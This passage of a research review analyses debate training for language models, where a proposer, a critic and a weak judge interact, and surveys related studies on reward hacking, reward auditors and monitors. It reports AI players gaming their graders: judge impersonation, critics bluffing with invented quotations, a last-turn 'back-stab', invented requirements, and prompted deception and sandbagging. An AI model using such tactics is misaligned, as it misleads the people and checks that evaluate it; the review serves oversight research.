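The policy hacked the weakened judge faster than the standard one. Adding a critique kept judge MCC more stable, and adding a rebuttal helped further. Accuracy on held-out problems also rose with a critique and rose again with a rebuttal. The policy trained against the weakened judge with both was nearly as accurate as the policy trained against the standard judge with only a critique.

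Judge MCC started lower with the weakened judge and a rebuttal than with the standard judge and one critique, but it fell at a similar rate in both setups. The team suggests that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level for keeping a policy accurate. This is plausible, because a judge that makes many random errors can still reward correct answers more often than wrong ones, which gives training a difference to build on. A judge whose verdicts keep getting worse will eventually reward the wrong behaviour. A low starting MCC still slows learning.

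In preliminary runs with the standard judge, a rebuttal did not help. Elasky and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from rebuttals in their successful pairings, which used models that hadn't been trained to debate. Rebuttals may have helped the weakened judge because the trained critic often bluffed and the judge was easily swayed, so the proposer had false accusations to answer.

One published transcript shows a rebuttal in use, but it is weak evidence that the rebuttal helped. The problem was to find positive numbers $x$ and $y$ such that $y=\frac{3}{4}x$ and $x^y=y^x$. The proposer solved it correctly. The critic named no error and only urged the judge to check a derivative. In its rebuttal, the proposer called the derivative "standard and correct" and the criticism baseless. The judge accepted the answer in four short sentences.

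The rebuttal added almost no mathematics to the original answer, so the judge might have accepted that answer without the rebuttal. Rerunning the judge on a large set of debates with the rebuttals removed would show how often rebuttals change the verdict.

The trained proposer didn't always use its second turn well. It learned to write in bold and capital letters and to accuse the critic of bad behaviour, which the team says it hadn't hoped for. Even so, the judge seemed to pay more attention to mathematical details when there was a rebuttal. Both players may have used the same tricks, which would leave neither with much of an advantage.

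Adding a rebuttal left about a third of each batch for training the proposer's original answers, compared with half when there was only a critique. Some of the slower decline may therefore reflect less training on those answers rather than better judging.

### Players told to mislead the judge

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give convincing but wrong answers. They told it to solve the problem correctly in private, then hide one subtle error that changed the final answer. In some runs with the weakened judge, they also instructed the critic to defend wrong answers and invent flaws in right ones. The judge received its normal prompt.

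The deception could be clumsy, as an early transcript shows. The problem was to find the smallest positive integer $n$ such that $n$ and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different when rounded down. The correct answer is 4096. The proposer's method found no solution, but the proposer answered 1024 anyway. The judge, which had no critic to help it, at one point wrote that 1024 was the known answer to this competition problem. It then recalculated the roots, found that the seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2, and rejected the answer.

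Accuracy in these runs started much lower, but the policy soon learned to ignore the instruction. Peak accuracy came close to its level under normal prompts, both with and without a critic. A critic again led to a higher peak and a more reliable judge. With the weakened judge, judge-only training still ended in hacking, but later. The team thinks the policy spent about the first 20% of training learning to disregard its prompt. By then its reward was already high, so it had less to gain from hacking.

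Surprisingly, when both players were instructed to mislead the weakened judge, peak accuracy roughly matched that of ordinary debate, although the judge's verdicts were worse. Throughout training, the critic claimed to find arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge kept accepting those claims. A proposer can evidently improve even when the critic is often dishonest, as long as correct answers still win more often than wrong ones.

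These runs show that reward can override an instruction, but they are a mild test, as the team acknowledges. A policy that tries to be wrong loses verdicts it could have won by being right, so training can easily increase its reward by making it more accurate. If deception earned as much reward as honesty, training would have no such pressure to remove it. Selective underperformance may also be harder to remove. In a 2026 post, Brown, Kirch and colleagues described telling debaters to underperform only on health questions. Accuracy recovered more slowly on those questions than on other topics, especially in longer debates.

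### How certain the difference is

Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that the peak is higher with a critic than without one, but they warn that this figure is overconfident. The calculation treats every answer as independent, although answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together because some questions are harder than others.

Kohli's formula for judges with correlated errors also applies to correlated answers. In an invented example with eight answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the sample would be worth less than a quarter of its apparent size. The 99.87% would then fall to about 92%, which still favours the critic but is much less conclusive.

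The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs. Two runs with identical settings can differ in accuracy because the order of the data and the sampled answers are random. Measuring this variation requires more runs, since grading more answers only makes the estimate for each run more precise.

Other studies differ widely on how large this variation might be. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for programming, trained models with three random seeds per setting. The standard deviation in accuracy was under 0.5 points for models with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with seven billion. If the DeepMind runs had a standard deviation of one point, a 2.1-point difference between the average of four runs and the average of three would be nearly three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce.

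*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found much more variation. Three runs of the same fine-tuning setup differed by up to 7.7 points: two scored close to 76 and one scored 68.7. With that much variation, a two-point difference between a group of three runs and a group of four would mean very little. But those runs used supervised fine-tuning, so the programming study is a closer comparison.

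Three of the four debate runs had different word limits, and the fourth used a different prompt for the critic. Kenton and colleagues combined them after checking that their peaks and learning curves were similar, and they report that these runs varied about as much as the three judge-only seeds. This similarity suggests that the result didn't depend on one particular word limit.

Another problem is that the method for finding each run's peak probably favours debate. It selects the point in training where measured accuracy is most convincingly high, then uses the answers from around that point. A long plateau gives more chances than a brief peak for one measurement to come out high by luck. The published intervals imply that each debate run's peak is based on roughly half as many answers as each judge-only run's peak, and has a standard error of about one point. Picking the best of ten independent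 measurements with that error would overstate accuracy by about 1.5 points on average.

The actual bias is probably smaller, because neighbouring measurements may share questions and so aren't fully independent, and because the judge-only peaks must be somewhat inflated too. Still, it could account for a meaningful part of a 2.1-point difference. Comparing average accuracy over a period fixed in advance would avoid this bias and also measure lasting accuracy, where the benefit of a critic seems to be larger.

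The 45% figure is less certain than the difference itself because it depends on a single RLVR run. The figure would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The team expects RLVR to vary less than the other methods because an answer checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer. But the run's training reward began to fall about 40% of the way through, after accuracy on held-out problems had already levelled off. It is safer to conclude that a critic closed some of the gap than to rely on the exact percentage.

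### Whether slower learning explains the result

The difference in learning rates is the most serious problem for the comparison. Training with a critic used a quarter of the judge-only learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's answers, so the proposer received roughly one-eighth as much training per step. A policy that learns more slowly will take longer to find an exploit and use it widely, with or without a critic.

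The paper reports no judge-only run at the lower learning rate, so slower learning could account for much of the same pattern. In judge-only training, impersonation reached 90% of answers 30% of the way through the run. If a quarter of the learning rate made learning four times slower, impersonation would reach that level at 120% of the run's length, after training had ended. Adjusting for the smaller share of the batch as well would move that point to 240%.

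The earlier worked example raises the same concern. With no critic and a β of 0.02, 87% of answers impersonate the judge and 6% are correct. At a β of 0.08, which applies a quarter of the optimisation pressure, 86% are correct, 13% are shortcuts and about 1% are impersonations. Slower learning alone therefore leaves some shortcuts and almost no impersonation, much like the proposer's behaviour in the DeepMind debates. We can't tell from the change in exploits whether the critic or the learning rate was responsible.

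Experiments on programming problems show that the learning rate can have a large effect. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which small models could exploit loopholes in the program that scored their code. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the answers used a loophole, or the last step if a run never reached that level.

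In one setting, they cut the learning rate of a four-billion-parameter model from $7\times10^{-5}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$. All ten runs apparently finished without reaching the onset of hacking. The paper doesn't state this directly, but two methods of predicting the onset both had exactly zero error in that setting, as would happen if every run had received the same last-step value. The cut was smaller than DeepMind's, and no critic was involved.

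Deng and colleagues also found that sampling more answers to each question can make hacking start earlier, because a rare exploit is more likely to appear and be rewarded. Training with a critic may delay hacking, since fewer of the samples are the proposer's answers. However, runs with this model and the same type of loophole averaged fewer than 200 steps. In a slower run, hacking that hasn't appeared by then may still appear later.

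Several of DeepMind's results are hard to explain by slow learning alone. With the critic, accuracy rose about two points above the judge-only peak and stayed level for the remaining 60% of training. If a lower learning rate only slowed the judge-only run, accuracy should have reached the same peak and then started to fall. A lower learning rate could raise the peak somewhat by making each update less erratic, but it wouldn't obviously prevent the decline that followed in every judge-only run.

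The team also had proposers and critics from slightly different points in training play against each other. Later proposers beat the same critic more often until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. After those points, neither showed consistent progress. This suggests that both had roughly stopped improving, but it doesn't rule out a rare exploit that was becoming more common too slowly to affect the win rate.

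The weakened judge's MCC fell noticeably even when training included a critic, so these runs were long enough for verdicts to get worse when the judge was easy to fool. The standard judge's MCC fell much less. The judge's ability clearly mattered, and if both sets of debate runs used the same reduced learning rate, pace alone can't explain the difference between them.

A longer run is one way to find out whether hacking has only been delayed. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model in environments with loopholes and tested ways to penalise it for using them. When hacking emerged varied between runs, so they chose a run length meant to let the behaviour settle fully if it occurred. The DeepMind paper doesn't establish that its debate runs at the lower learning rate were long enough for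 any hacking to settle.

Slower learning probably explains some of the delay in DeepMind's experiment and could explain most of the missing impersonation. It explains the long period of stable accuracy less well. The clearest test would be to train on the judge's verdicts alone at the reduced learning rate, with the same number of proposer answers per step as in debate, and to continue both kinds of run until the policies had moved equally far from their starting point. If accuracy then fell only in the judge-only runs, the critic would be the reason it stayed stable in debate.

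## Whether the critic has to be trained

A fixed critic follows a prompt and doesn't change during training. An adaptive critic learns from its exchanges with the current proposer, as DeepMind's did by sharing the proposer's weights. Training a critic uses up part of each batch and makes the run less stable, so a fixed critic would be preferable if it worked as well. Enough optimisation should, in theory, defeat a fixed critic. Fixed critics have worked well in experiments with light selection, but they apparently gave no benefit in DeepMind's full training runs.

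### Why a fixed critic should eventually fail

Suppose a critic $\kappa$ writes a critique $c$ of answer $y$, and the judge then accepts the answer with probability $J(x,y,c)$. If neither model changes, the proposer's expected reward is

$$r(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\kappa(x,y)}\big[J(x,y,c)\big]$$

With a fixed critic, the reward depends only on the question and the answer, as it does with a judge alone. A fixed critic and a fixed judge therefore amount to a single fixed grader. It may be much better than the judge alone, but it still misses flaws that the critic doesn't point out and the judge wouldn't notice unaided.

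In the worked example, when the critic exposed only impersonation, the confident shortcut made up 92% of answers at β = 0.01. A fixed critic would never correct this. An adaptive critic would by then be training mostly on answers that used the shortcut, and it would earn more reward for any critique that exposed one. The shortcut's pass rate would then fall because the shortcut had become common.

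Two papers study critics that help a policy revise its work. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports that a frozen critic's feedback becomes less useful as the policy improves, which it calls critic staleness. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) explains that the policy starts to make different mistakes and also becomes able to use advice that was once too difficult. Its method alternates between updating the critic against a fixed policy and updating the policy with the new critic's help. Only the first reason, the change in mistakes, applies to a critic that argues before a judge, because its arguments aren't meant to help the proposer improve.

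Adaptation also has risks. A critic that trains only on current answers can lose the ability to catch an old exploit, which then returns. And when a judge's verdict is the critic's only reward, the critic may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of exposing the proposer's.

Earlier debate research doesn't settle how much adaptation matters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training debaters on reading questions made the judge more accurate. But both sides trained together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of an adaptive opponent.

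### Selecting answers and critiques separately

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n to vary the pressure on each side independently. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution. Some experiments added 20 rebuttals to every critique, which took about 52,500 calls and cost roughly $500 per question. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its hidden reasoning switched off to save money, and the main judge was the weaker open model Qwen3.6-35B. The judge answered "yes" or "no" in a single token, and the probability of "yes" was the score.

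For each solution, the calculation first finds the average score that would remain if the critic drew $m$ critiques and kept the most damaging one. It then applies the best-of-n formula to those averages, as if the proposer drew $n$ solutions and kept the one with the highest average. The main result is how often that solution is correct. Setting $m$ to 1 gives a fixed critic, while a larger $m$ gives one that selects critiques to lower the score of the particular solution it is judging.

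An invented example shows when the critic's selection could matter. Suppose a correct solution scores 0.6 after any critique, while a wrong one scores 0.7 after 90% of critiques and 0.1 after the other 10%, which contain a counterexample. With $m=1$, the wrong solution averages 0.64 and wins. With $m=10$, the critic finds a counterexample 65% of the time, so the wrong solution's average falls to 0.31 and the correct one wins. But if 10% of critiques of the correct solution are false accusations that also cut its score to 0.1, its average falls to 0.27 and the wrong solution wins again. Selecting more strongly for damaging critiques therefore helps only if critiques of real flaws lower scores more than false accusations do.

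The main analysis covered 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong but sometimes got right. They came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier set of the grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs). The table shows how accuracy changed.

| | Code | ARC puzzles | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting against the judge alone | Fell | Rose about 20 points | Signs of judge hacking |
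| Adding a fixed critic | Repaired the damage | Little room left to improve | Repaired the damage |
| Optimising the critic | No measurable change | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Adding a rebuttal | Rose | Rose | Fell |

On code and Lean, the fixed critic lowered the judge's approval and raised accuracy, as expected if it was exposing wrong answers that the judge had approved. But on Lean, rebuttals raised approval and lowered accuracy. The prompt may have contributed, because it told the proposer never to concede, and to name the lemma and defend its use if the critic doubted that it existed. A judge that can't look up the lemma has little to rely on except the proposer's confidence.

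Critiques and rebuttals also add a lot of text, so Arcadia Alignment ran a control in which the proposer could think for as many tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal together. This raised accuracy on all three tasks. Debate still did better on code and puzzles, but using the extra thinking to improve the first attempt did better on Lean proofs.

The pattern held for several other debaters and judges, and for 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet solved only some of the time. The estimates are still imprecise, so a small benefit from a better critic could easily have gone unnoticed. On code with rebuttals, optimising the critic looked mildly helpful, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the effect was real. Estimates also become noisier as $m$ grows, because they rely on fewer of the 50 critiques.

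### When a stronger critique helps

Results differed between the questions in the average. Selecting for damaging critiques raised accuracy on five of the ten coding questions, mostly because the selected critiques were more likely to contain a numerical counterexample.

One of these questions asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree with $N$ arms of length $M$, starting at the centre. The proposer had guessed the formula $NM(NM+N-1)$ because it gave the right answer, 20, for the only sample provided. A weak critique tested the formula on two arms of length one, calculated the true answer as 6, and found that the formula matched. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique used the same case but gave the true answer as 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

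The formula does fail on this example, which Arcadia Alignment presents as a successful counterexample. The stronger critique was right about the program but made an arithmetic mistake that the judge didn't catch. The correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches the end of one arm, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other end then takes three more steps on average. The same kind of arithmetic mistake could persuade the judge to reject a correct program.

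On another question, optimising the critic reduced accuracy. The program searched for the cheapest combination of machines with a method that can miss the minimum when costs rise and fall unevenly. Even the most damaging critique described this weakness only in general terms, and its worked example miscalculated the costs and ended with the program finding the right minimum. When no critique in the pool contains a working counterexample, selection can only favour critiques for how they present their attack.

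### Why DeepMind's frozen critics did worse

Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary debate runs with frozen critics performed about as well as judge-only training, or worse. They conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential, which is a strong claim to base on preliminary runs for which they give no figures. Still, this result matters more than the best-of-n result in one respect, because it comes from reinforcement learning.

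The two findings can both be true, because best-of-n applies much less optimisation pressure than a full training run. A critic that works under best-of-n may still fail after thousands of updates. On some tasks, accuracy with a critic was just starting to fall at the strongest selection, which may have been the beginning of such a failure. The group suggests that optimising the critic might help only once the proposer has learned to beat a prompted critic. Nobody has yet tested this with enough optimisation pressure.

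Best-of-n also can't show an exploit spreading from one question to others, and a fixed critic will probably miss the exploit each time it appears. DeepMind's experiment with a smaller dataset makes this explanation plausible, but testing it would require comparing fixed and adaptive critics in full training runs.

The judge's single-token verdicts are a less likely explanation for why optimising the critic made no clear difference. On the coding questions, Arcadia Alignment let Qwen3.6-35B reason before deciding and used eight verdicts per transcript to estimate the score. This improved accuracy when the proposer faced the judge alone, but optimising the critic still made no clear difference. The test covered only one judge on one task, so it doesn't rule out the explanation.

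Another difference is that DeepMind's players could reason privately before writing, while Arcadia's couldn't. Without private reasoning, a critic starts listing flaws before it has found the real one. It often withdraws several of them, and by the time the critic reaches a genuine error, the judge may have stopped accepting its claims. Choosing among critiques like these might achieve little even if choosing among well-prepared ones would help. Arcadia acknowledges the problem but hasn't tested a critic with private reasoning.

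A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post tested a further explanation, that even the "unoptimised" critic had an advantage because each solution's score was an average over many critiques. It separated the effect of this averaging from that of picking the most damaging critique. Averaging had a large effect, while picking had almost none except on code with rebuttals.

Averaging scores over many critiques could matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose correct answers score 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.5, but a score typically varies by 0.2 depending on the critique. With one critique each, the correct answer outscores the wrong one 64% of the time. With scores averaged over 50 critiques each, it does so more than 99% of the time. In DeepMind's main experiment, each answer received one critique. Reinforcement learning can average out such noise over many updates, but more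 slowly.

The prompts may also have mattered. Arcadia's critic was instructed never to concede. DeepMind's critic tended to concede at first, until reward trained it out of the habit, but a frozen critic would have kept it. DeepMind's paper doesn't specify which prompt its frozen critics used. If it was the default, which asked them to confirm correct solutions, they may have approved many wrong answers, and a stricter prompt might have fixed some of the problem without training.

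A frozen critic may also have been too weak, because the policy soon became better at mathematics than it was at the start. A critic that shared the policy's weights improved with it. Elasky and colleagues advise checking that a critic can classify answers better than the judge before using it on a new set of questions. But training changes the policy's answers, so a fixed critic could pass this check at the start of a run and fail it later.

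Because the critic and the policy share weights, learning to find mistakes in other solutions might also directly improve the policy's own mathematics. Some of the benefit of training the critic would then come from something other than better verdicts, and training a critic with separate weights would show how much. Freezing a critic partway through would also be worth trying, since DeepMind's critic showed no consistent progress after about the first quarter of training.

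### A critic whose accusations get checked

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, compared fixed and trained critics directly, but they replaced the judge with a more reliable external validator. Their critic names one thing that is probably wrong with an answer, such as a false claim in a biography or an input on which a program fails, and the validator checks only that point. If the critic is right, it gets a reward of 1 and the proposer gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

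A single check can be enough because an answer is fully correct only if it meets every requirement. If $R(c)$ is 1 when the answer meets requirement $c$ and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\prod_c R(c)=\min_c R(c)$$

A perfect critic would always pick a requirement that the answer fails, if there is one, so checking its choice would be as good as checking every requirement. A real critic misses some failures. If it isn't updated during training, it may keep missing the same ones, and the proposer gets full reward for answers with those failures.

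For biographies, the validator compared claims with Wikipedia. The table shows the average number of facts in each eight-sentence biography on test topics.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

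With the fixed critic, the policy had a slightly higher share of correct facts, which was the study's main measure. Wu and colleagues call this result superficial because the policy achieved it partly by stating fewer facts. They have a point, since it ended up with fewer correct facts than before training. But training the critic led the policy to state 3.8 more correct facts and 1.1 more wrong ones than keeping the critic fixed, and some readers would prefer the shorter, slightly more accurate biography.

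The critics differ more clearly in how well they found errors. By the end of training, about 81% of the facts that the fixed critic flagged were correct. About 82% of all facts in the trained policy's biographies were correct, so the fixed critic was apparently doing no better than chance. About 60% of the facts that the trained critic flagged were correct, although the biographies were about as accurate overall. This comparison is rough, because the flagged facts come from training and the overall figures from test topics, but it is good evidence that the fixed critic could no longer pick out the policy's errors.

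Programming gave a similar result. Over three rounds of training, the share of the fixed critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%, even though the programs were getting better. Training the critic had a much smaller effect on the policy. On HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, the policy's score rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the fixed critic and to 93.3% with the trained one. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the two policies differed by only two problems.

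Training also took time to help. In a run with a larger model, the share of correct facts first fell from 65.3% to 64.1% because the critic was still flagging minor or non-existent errors. The share eventually reached 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed almost six times as many checks.

None of this shows that an adaptive critic works with a weak judge. *RLAC*'s critic can't win with a persuasive false accusation, because the validator looks up the answer. When the team replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, training made the policy slightly worse. A weak judge's accuracy falls somewhere between the validator's and that of random verdicts, but its mistakes are worse than random noise in one way, because a critic can learn to cause them.

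### An auditor trained on exploits, then frozen

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course by training the defender against an adaptive opponent and then freezing it. The grader is a reward model, which returns a score without written reasoning. In the first stage, a policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores from the reward model. A small classifier called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor detects an exploit, which pushes it toward exploits that the Auditor misses.

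To keep this contest balanced, the Auditor updates after a warm-up only when the Hacker is evading it. It also trains on stored older exploits that it found hard to detect, which reduces the risk of forgetting them.

In the second stage, a new policy trains with the frozen Auditor in place. If the reward model gives an answer the score $R$ and the Auditor puts the probability that it is genuine at $A$, the policy receives

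$$R\times A^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ controls how severe the penalty is. In one test, good answers had an average $A$ of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma=2$, an answer at the first level would keep 79% of its score and one at the second only 4%.

The most useful comparison is with a simpler defence that retrains the reward model once on the Hacker's answers. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

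| | Before training | No defence | Retrained reward model | Frozen Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute the Auditor's lead to its continuous monitoring, and describe the retrained reward model as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. But both are frozen at this stage, so the Auditor's lead must come from something else, such as the information in the activations or the way the penalty multiplies the score.

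The retrained reward model achieved 79% of the Auditor's reduction in sycophancy, 85% of its reduction in length and 64% of its reduction in gaming. This suggests that much of an adaptive opponent's value comes from finding exploits that developers can then use to train a fixed defence. For a debate, developers could train a critic against a proposer that deliberately seeks exploits, then freeze the critic for the main run. That might avoid some of the instability of training both together, although nobody has tried it with a weak language-model judge.

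The frozen Auditor can still miss exploits unlike those it was trained on. When it was trained on sycophancy and tested on length exploits, or the reverse, it separated exploits from good answers with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Between either of these and gaming in code, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, so the Auditor could miss most exploits of a kind absent from its training. Freezing the Auditor is safest when the Hacker has already found the exploits the policy is likely to find later, which is hard to confirm when the policy keeps getting more capable.

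## How critics learn to fool the judge

*RLAC*'s critic got no reward for a false accusation because an external validator checked each one. In a debate, the critic only has to convince a weak judge, so a persuasive false accusation earns as much reward as a real one. The proposer is already rewarded when the judge accepts wrong answers, and training the critic adds a second optimiser that is rewarded when the same judge rejects right ones. If the critic learns faster than the proposer, the judge's typical error changes from false acceptance to false rejection.

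Critics are more likely to learn to fool the judge as the proposer improves. When the final answer is right, the critic can win only by misleading the judge. If the proposer is right 75% of the time, that is the case for three-quarters of the answers the critic trains on. DeepMind's training compares several critiques of the same answer, so when that answer is right, the training reinforces whichever critique misled the judge most.

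When a critic learns to fool the judge, the proposer's reward falls instead of rising. This could equally mean that the critic has become good at finding real flaws, and without known answers, a developer can't easily tell which has happened.

### Harsh critiques and late attacks

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) reported the clearest example in a research update on debate training. Kenton and colleagues describe the update as concurrent with their own study. Wells, Velja and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct as both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In a two-turn version, the critic replied once to the proposer's answer. A four-turn version added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final statement from the critic.

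Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run, and both versions of debate scored between judge-only training and RLVR. But in the four-turn version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more right answers. With Qwen3-30B-A3B itself as the judge, false rejections also rose, but more slowly and by a smaller amount. That judge was almost perfect at the start, so a critic could add little, and all the training methods reached similar accuracy.

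Transcripts show that the critic learned to attack every answer in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a flaw. A typical complaint was that the answer wasn't a complete proof. MATH problems ask for a final answer, so a missing proof doesn't make the answer wrong. The critic had in effect invented a requirement, much as one of Liu and colleagues' policies did to get a favorable judgment from GPT-4.1.

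In the four-turn version, the critic also learned what the team calls a "back-stab". It first said the answer appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut. It then exploited its last-mover advantage by declaring the answer incorrect in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The accuracy gain is weak evidence for debate. It comes from a single random seed, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than into those for judge-only training. Each turn was also limited to 768 tokens, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish a solution within that limit, which almost any judge would reward. The evidence of critic hacking is stronger, because the hacking appeared with both judges and the transcripts show the tactics. More seeds would help and needn't be expensive, since the team put the cost of 100 training steps at about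 $250.

### What DeepMind's critic learned

Kenton and colleagues saw accuracy collapse without a word limit because the critic exploited the judge's preference for long text. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every question.

Length can help a dishonest critic even if the judge doesn't prefer long critiques, because a long critique has room for many accusations. Suppose a judge correctly dismisses 95% of false accusations, and its mistakes are independent. A right answer then survives one false accusation 95% of the time, but survives twenty only 36% of the time. A critic with a real counterexample needs only one accusation, so a word limit should hurt bluffing more than honest criticism.

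The limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented the collapse. The prompt stated the limit, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. Wells and colleagues allowed 768 tokens, or several hundred words, which may be one reason their critic did more damage. Their judge was also weaker. Their policy could already solve most of the problems, according to Kenton and colleagues, which would have left the critic few real flaws to find.

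Against the standard judge, DeepMind's critic learned to point out skipped steps and unsupported claims, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but they sometimes won a few. Even two votes gave the critic a reward of 0.25, so training could reinforce the habit. Basing the reward only on the majority verdict would remove that incentive, but the reward would then contain less information about how convincing each critique was.

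A critic's false accusations can sound exactly like its correct ones. In the transcripts described earlier, the critic was right about the minimisation problem and wrong about the geometric sequences, but both times it claimed to have found a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase taken from its prompt. The judge could tell the two accusations apart only by checking the mathematics.

The weakened judge checked much less, and the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, often in bold or capital letters. Its valid criticisms were nearly always about copying mistakes. These are probably the easiest flaws for such a judge to confirm, so the critic had little reason to look for deeper ones.

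Instructions didn't prevent this behaviour. The critic's default prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and described misleading the judge as a failure in that role. An alternative prompt asked for the strongest possible evidence against the answer. Training produced the same behaviour with either prompt. The judge's prompt included a warning that the critic might attack a correct solution, but the weakened judge was still easy to sway.

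### How accuracy can rise when the judge is fooled

Wells and colleagues' proposer kept improving even as the judge rejected more of its right answers, because reinforcement learning compares answers with one another. If the judge passes 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the proposer loses most debates, but it still wins more often when its answer is right.

The table compares this judge with the one in the first column of the earlier MCC example. In both cases, 60 of the 100 answers are right.

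| | Earlier judge | Judge fooled by a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 5% |
| Difference | 60 points | 15 points |
| Verdicts that are correct | 82% | 50% |
| Judge MCC | 0.62 | 0.21 |

The fooled judge gives the correct verdict only half the time, yet training on its verdicts still favours right answers.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the theory for a common training method that compares several answers to the same question. Let $J$ be the pass rate of right answers minus the pass rate of wrong ones, here 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. In the simplest version of their model, the share of wrong answers, $w$, changes at the rate

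$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $q$ is the overall pass rate. Everything else on the right is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers become rarer. At zero, accuracy drifts, and below zero, wrong answers take over. The team trained a small model on Python problems with artificial errors in the reward, and accuracy rose or fell as the sign of $J$ predicted.

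By this formula, the proposer learns about a third as fast from the fooled judge in the table as from the earlier judge. The method divides rewards by their standard deviation, which partly makes up for the smaller difference. Wells and colleagues only subtracted the average reward, so in their setup the proposer would learn about a quarter as fast from the fooled judge.

A critic that wins almost every debate can stop the proposer from learning, even if the judge still prefers right answers. Suppose the proposer writes eight answers to each question and the judge gives each a single verdict. With the fooled judge, all eight fail on about 30% of questions, and the proposer learns nothing from those questions. If the pass rates drop to 2% for right answers and 0.5% for wrong ones, right answers are still four times as likely to pass, but all eight fail on about 89% of questions.

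That would explain why learning stalled, but not why DeepMind's proposer got worse. Perhaps $J$ fell to zero or below in those runs, or perhaps heavy training as a critic made the proposer worse at mathematics because the two roles shared weights. Kenton and colleagues don't report the pass rates needed to tell these explanations apart.

$J$ can turn negative if right answers are easier to attack than wrong ones. A careful solution that shows every step gives the critic more to object to than a short, confident one. If careful right answers pass 4% of the time and short wrong ones pass 5% of the time, training will favour the wrong ones.

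A positive $J$ can also hide an exploit, because $J$ averages over all wrong answers. Suppose ordinary wrong answers pass 5% of the time, but a rare shortcut passes 25% of the time because the critic seldom finds the missing step. If one wrong answer in a hundred uses the shortcut, wrong answers overall still pass less than 6% of the time. $J$ is well above zero, and accuracy improves at first. But the shortcut passes more often than right answers, so by the selection formula, strong enough optimisation will make it dominant.

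$J$ also changes while a critic trains. Rad and colleagues note that if the judge's error rates change, their equation gives only the direction of learning at a given moment. In Wells and colleagues' runs, false rejections rose, which would lower $J$ unless false acceptances fell just as fast. Accuracy was still rising when training ended, but that doesn't show what would have happened in a longer run.

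Experiments suggest that training can tolerate a moderate rate of random reward errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for every answer to a question. At a 20% reversal rate, the model's average test score late in training was within one point of its score with accurate rewards, although the uncertainty allowed for a loss of up to 2.9 points. At 30%, the score was about two points lower, and at 40% or more it dropped substantially. A reversal rate of $p$ multiplies the average push towards better answers by $1-2p$, so at 30% the push is 40% as strong as with accurate rewards.

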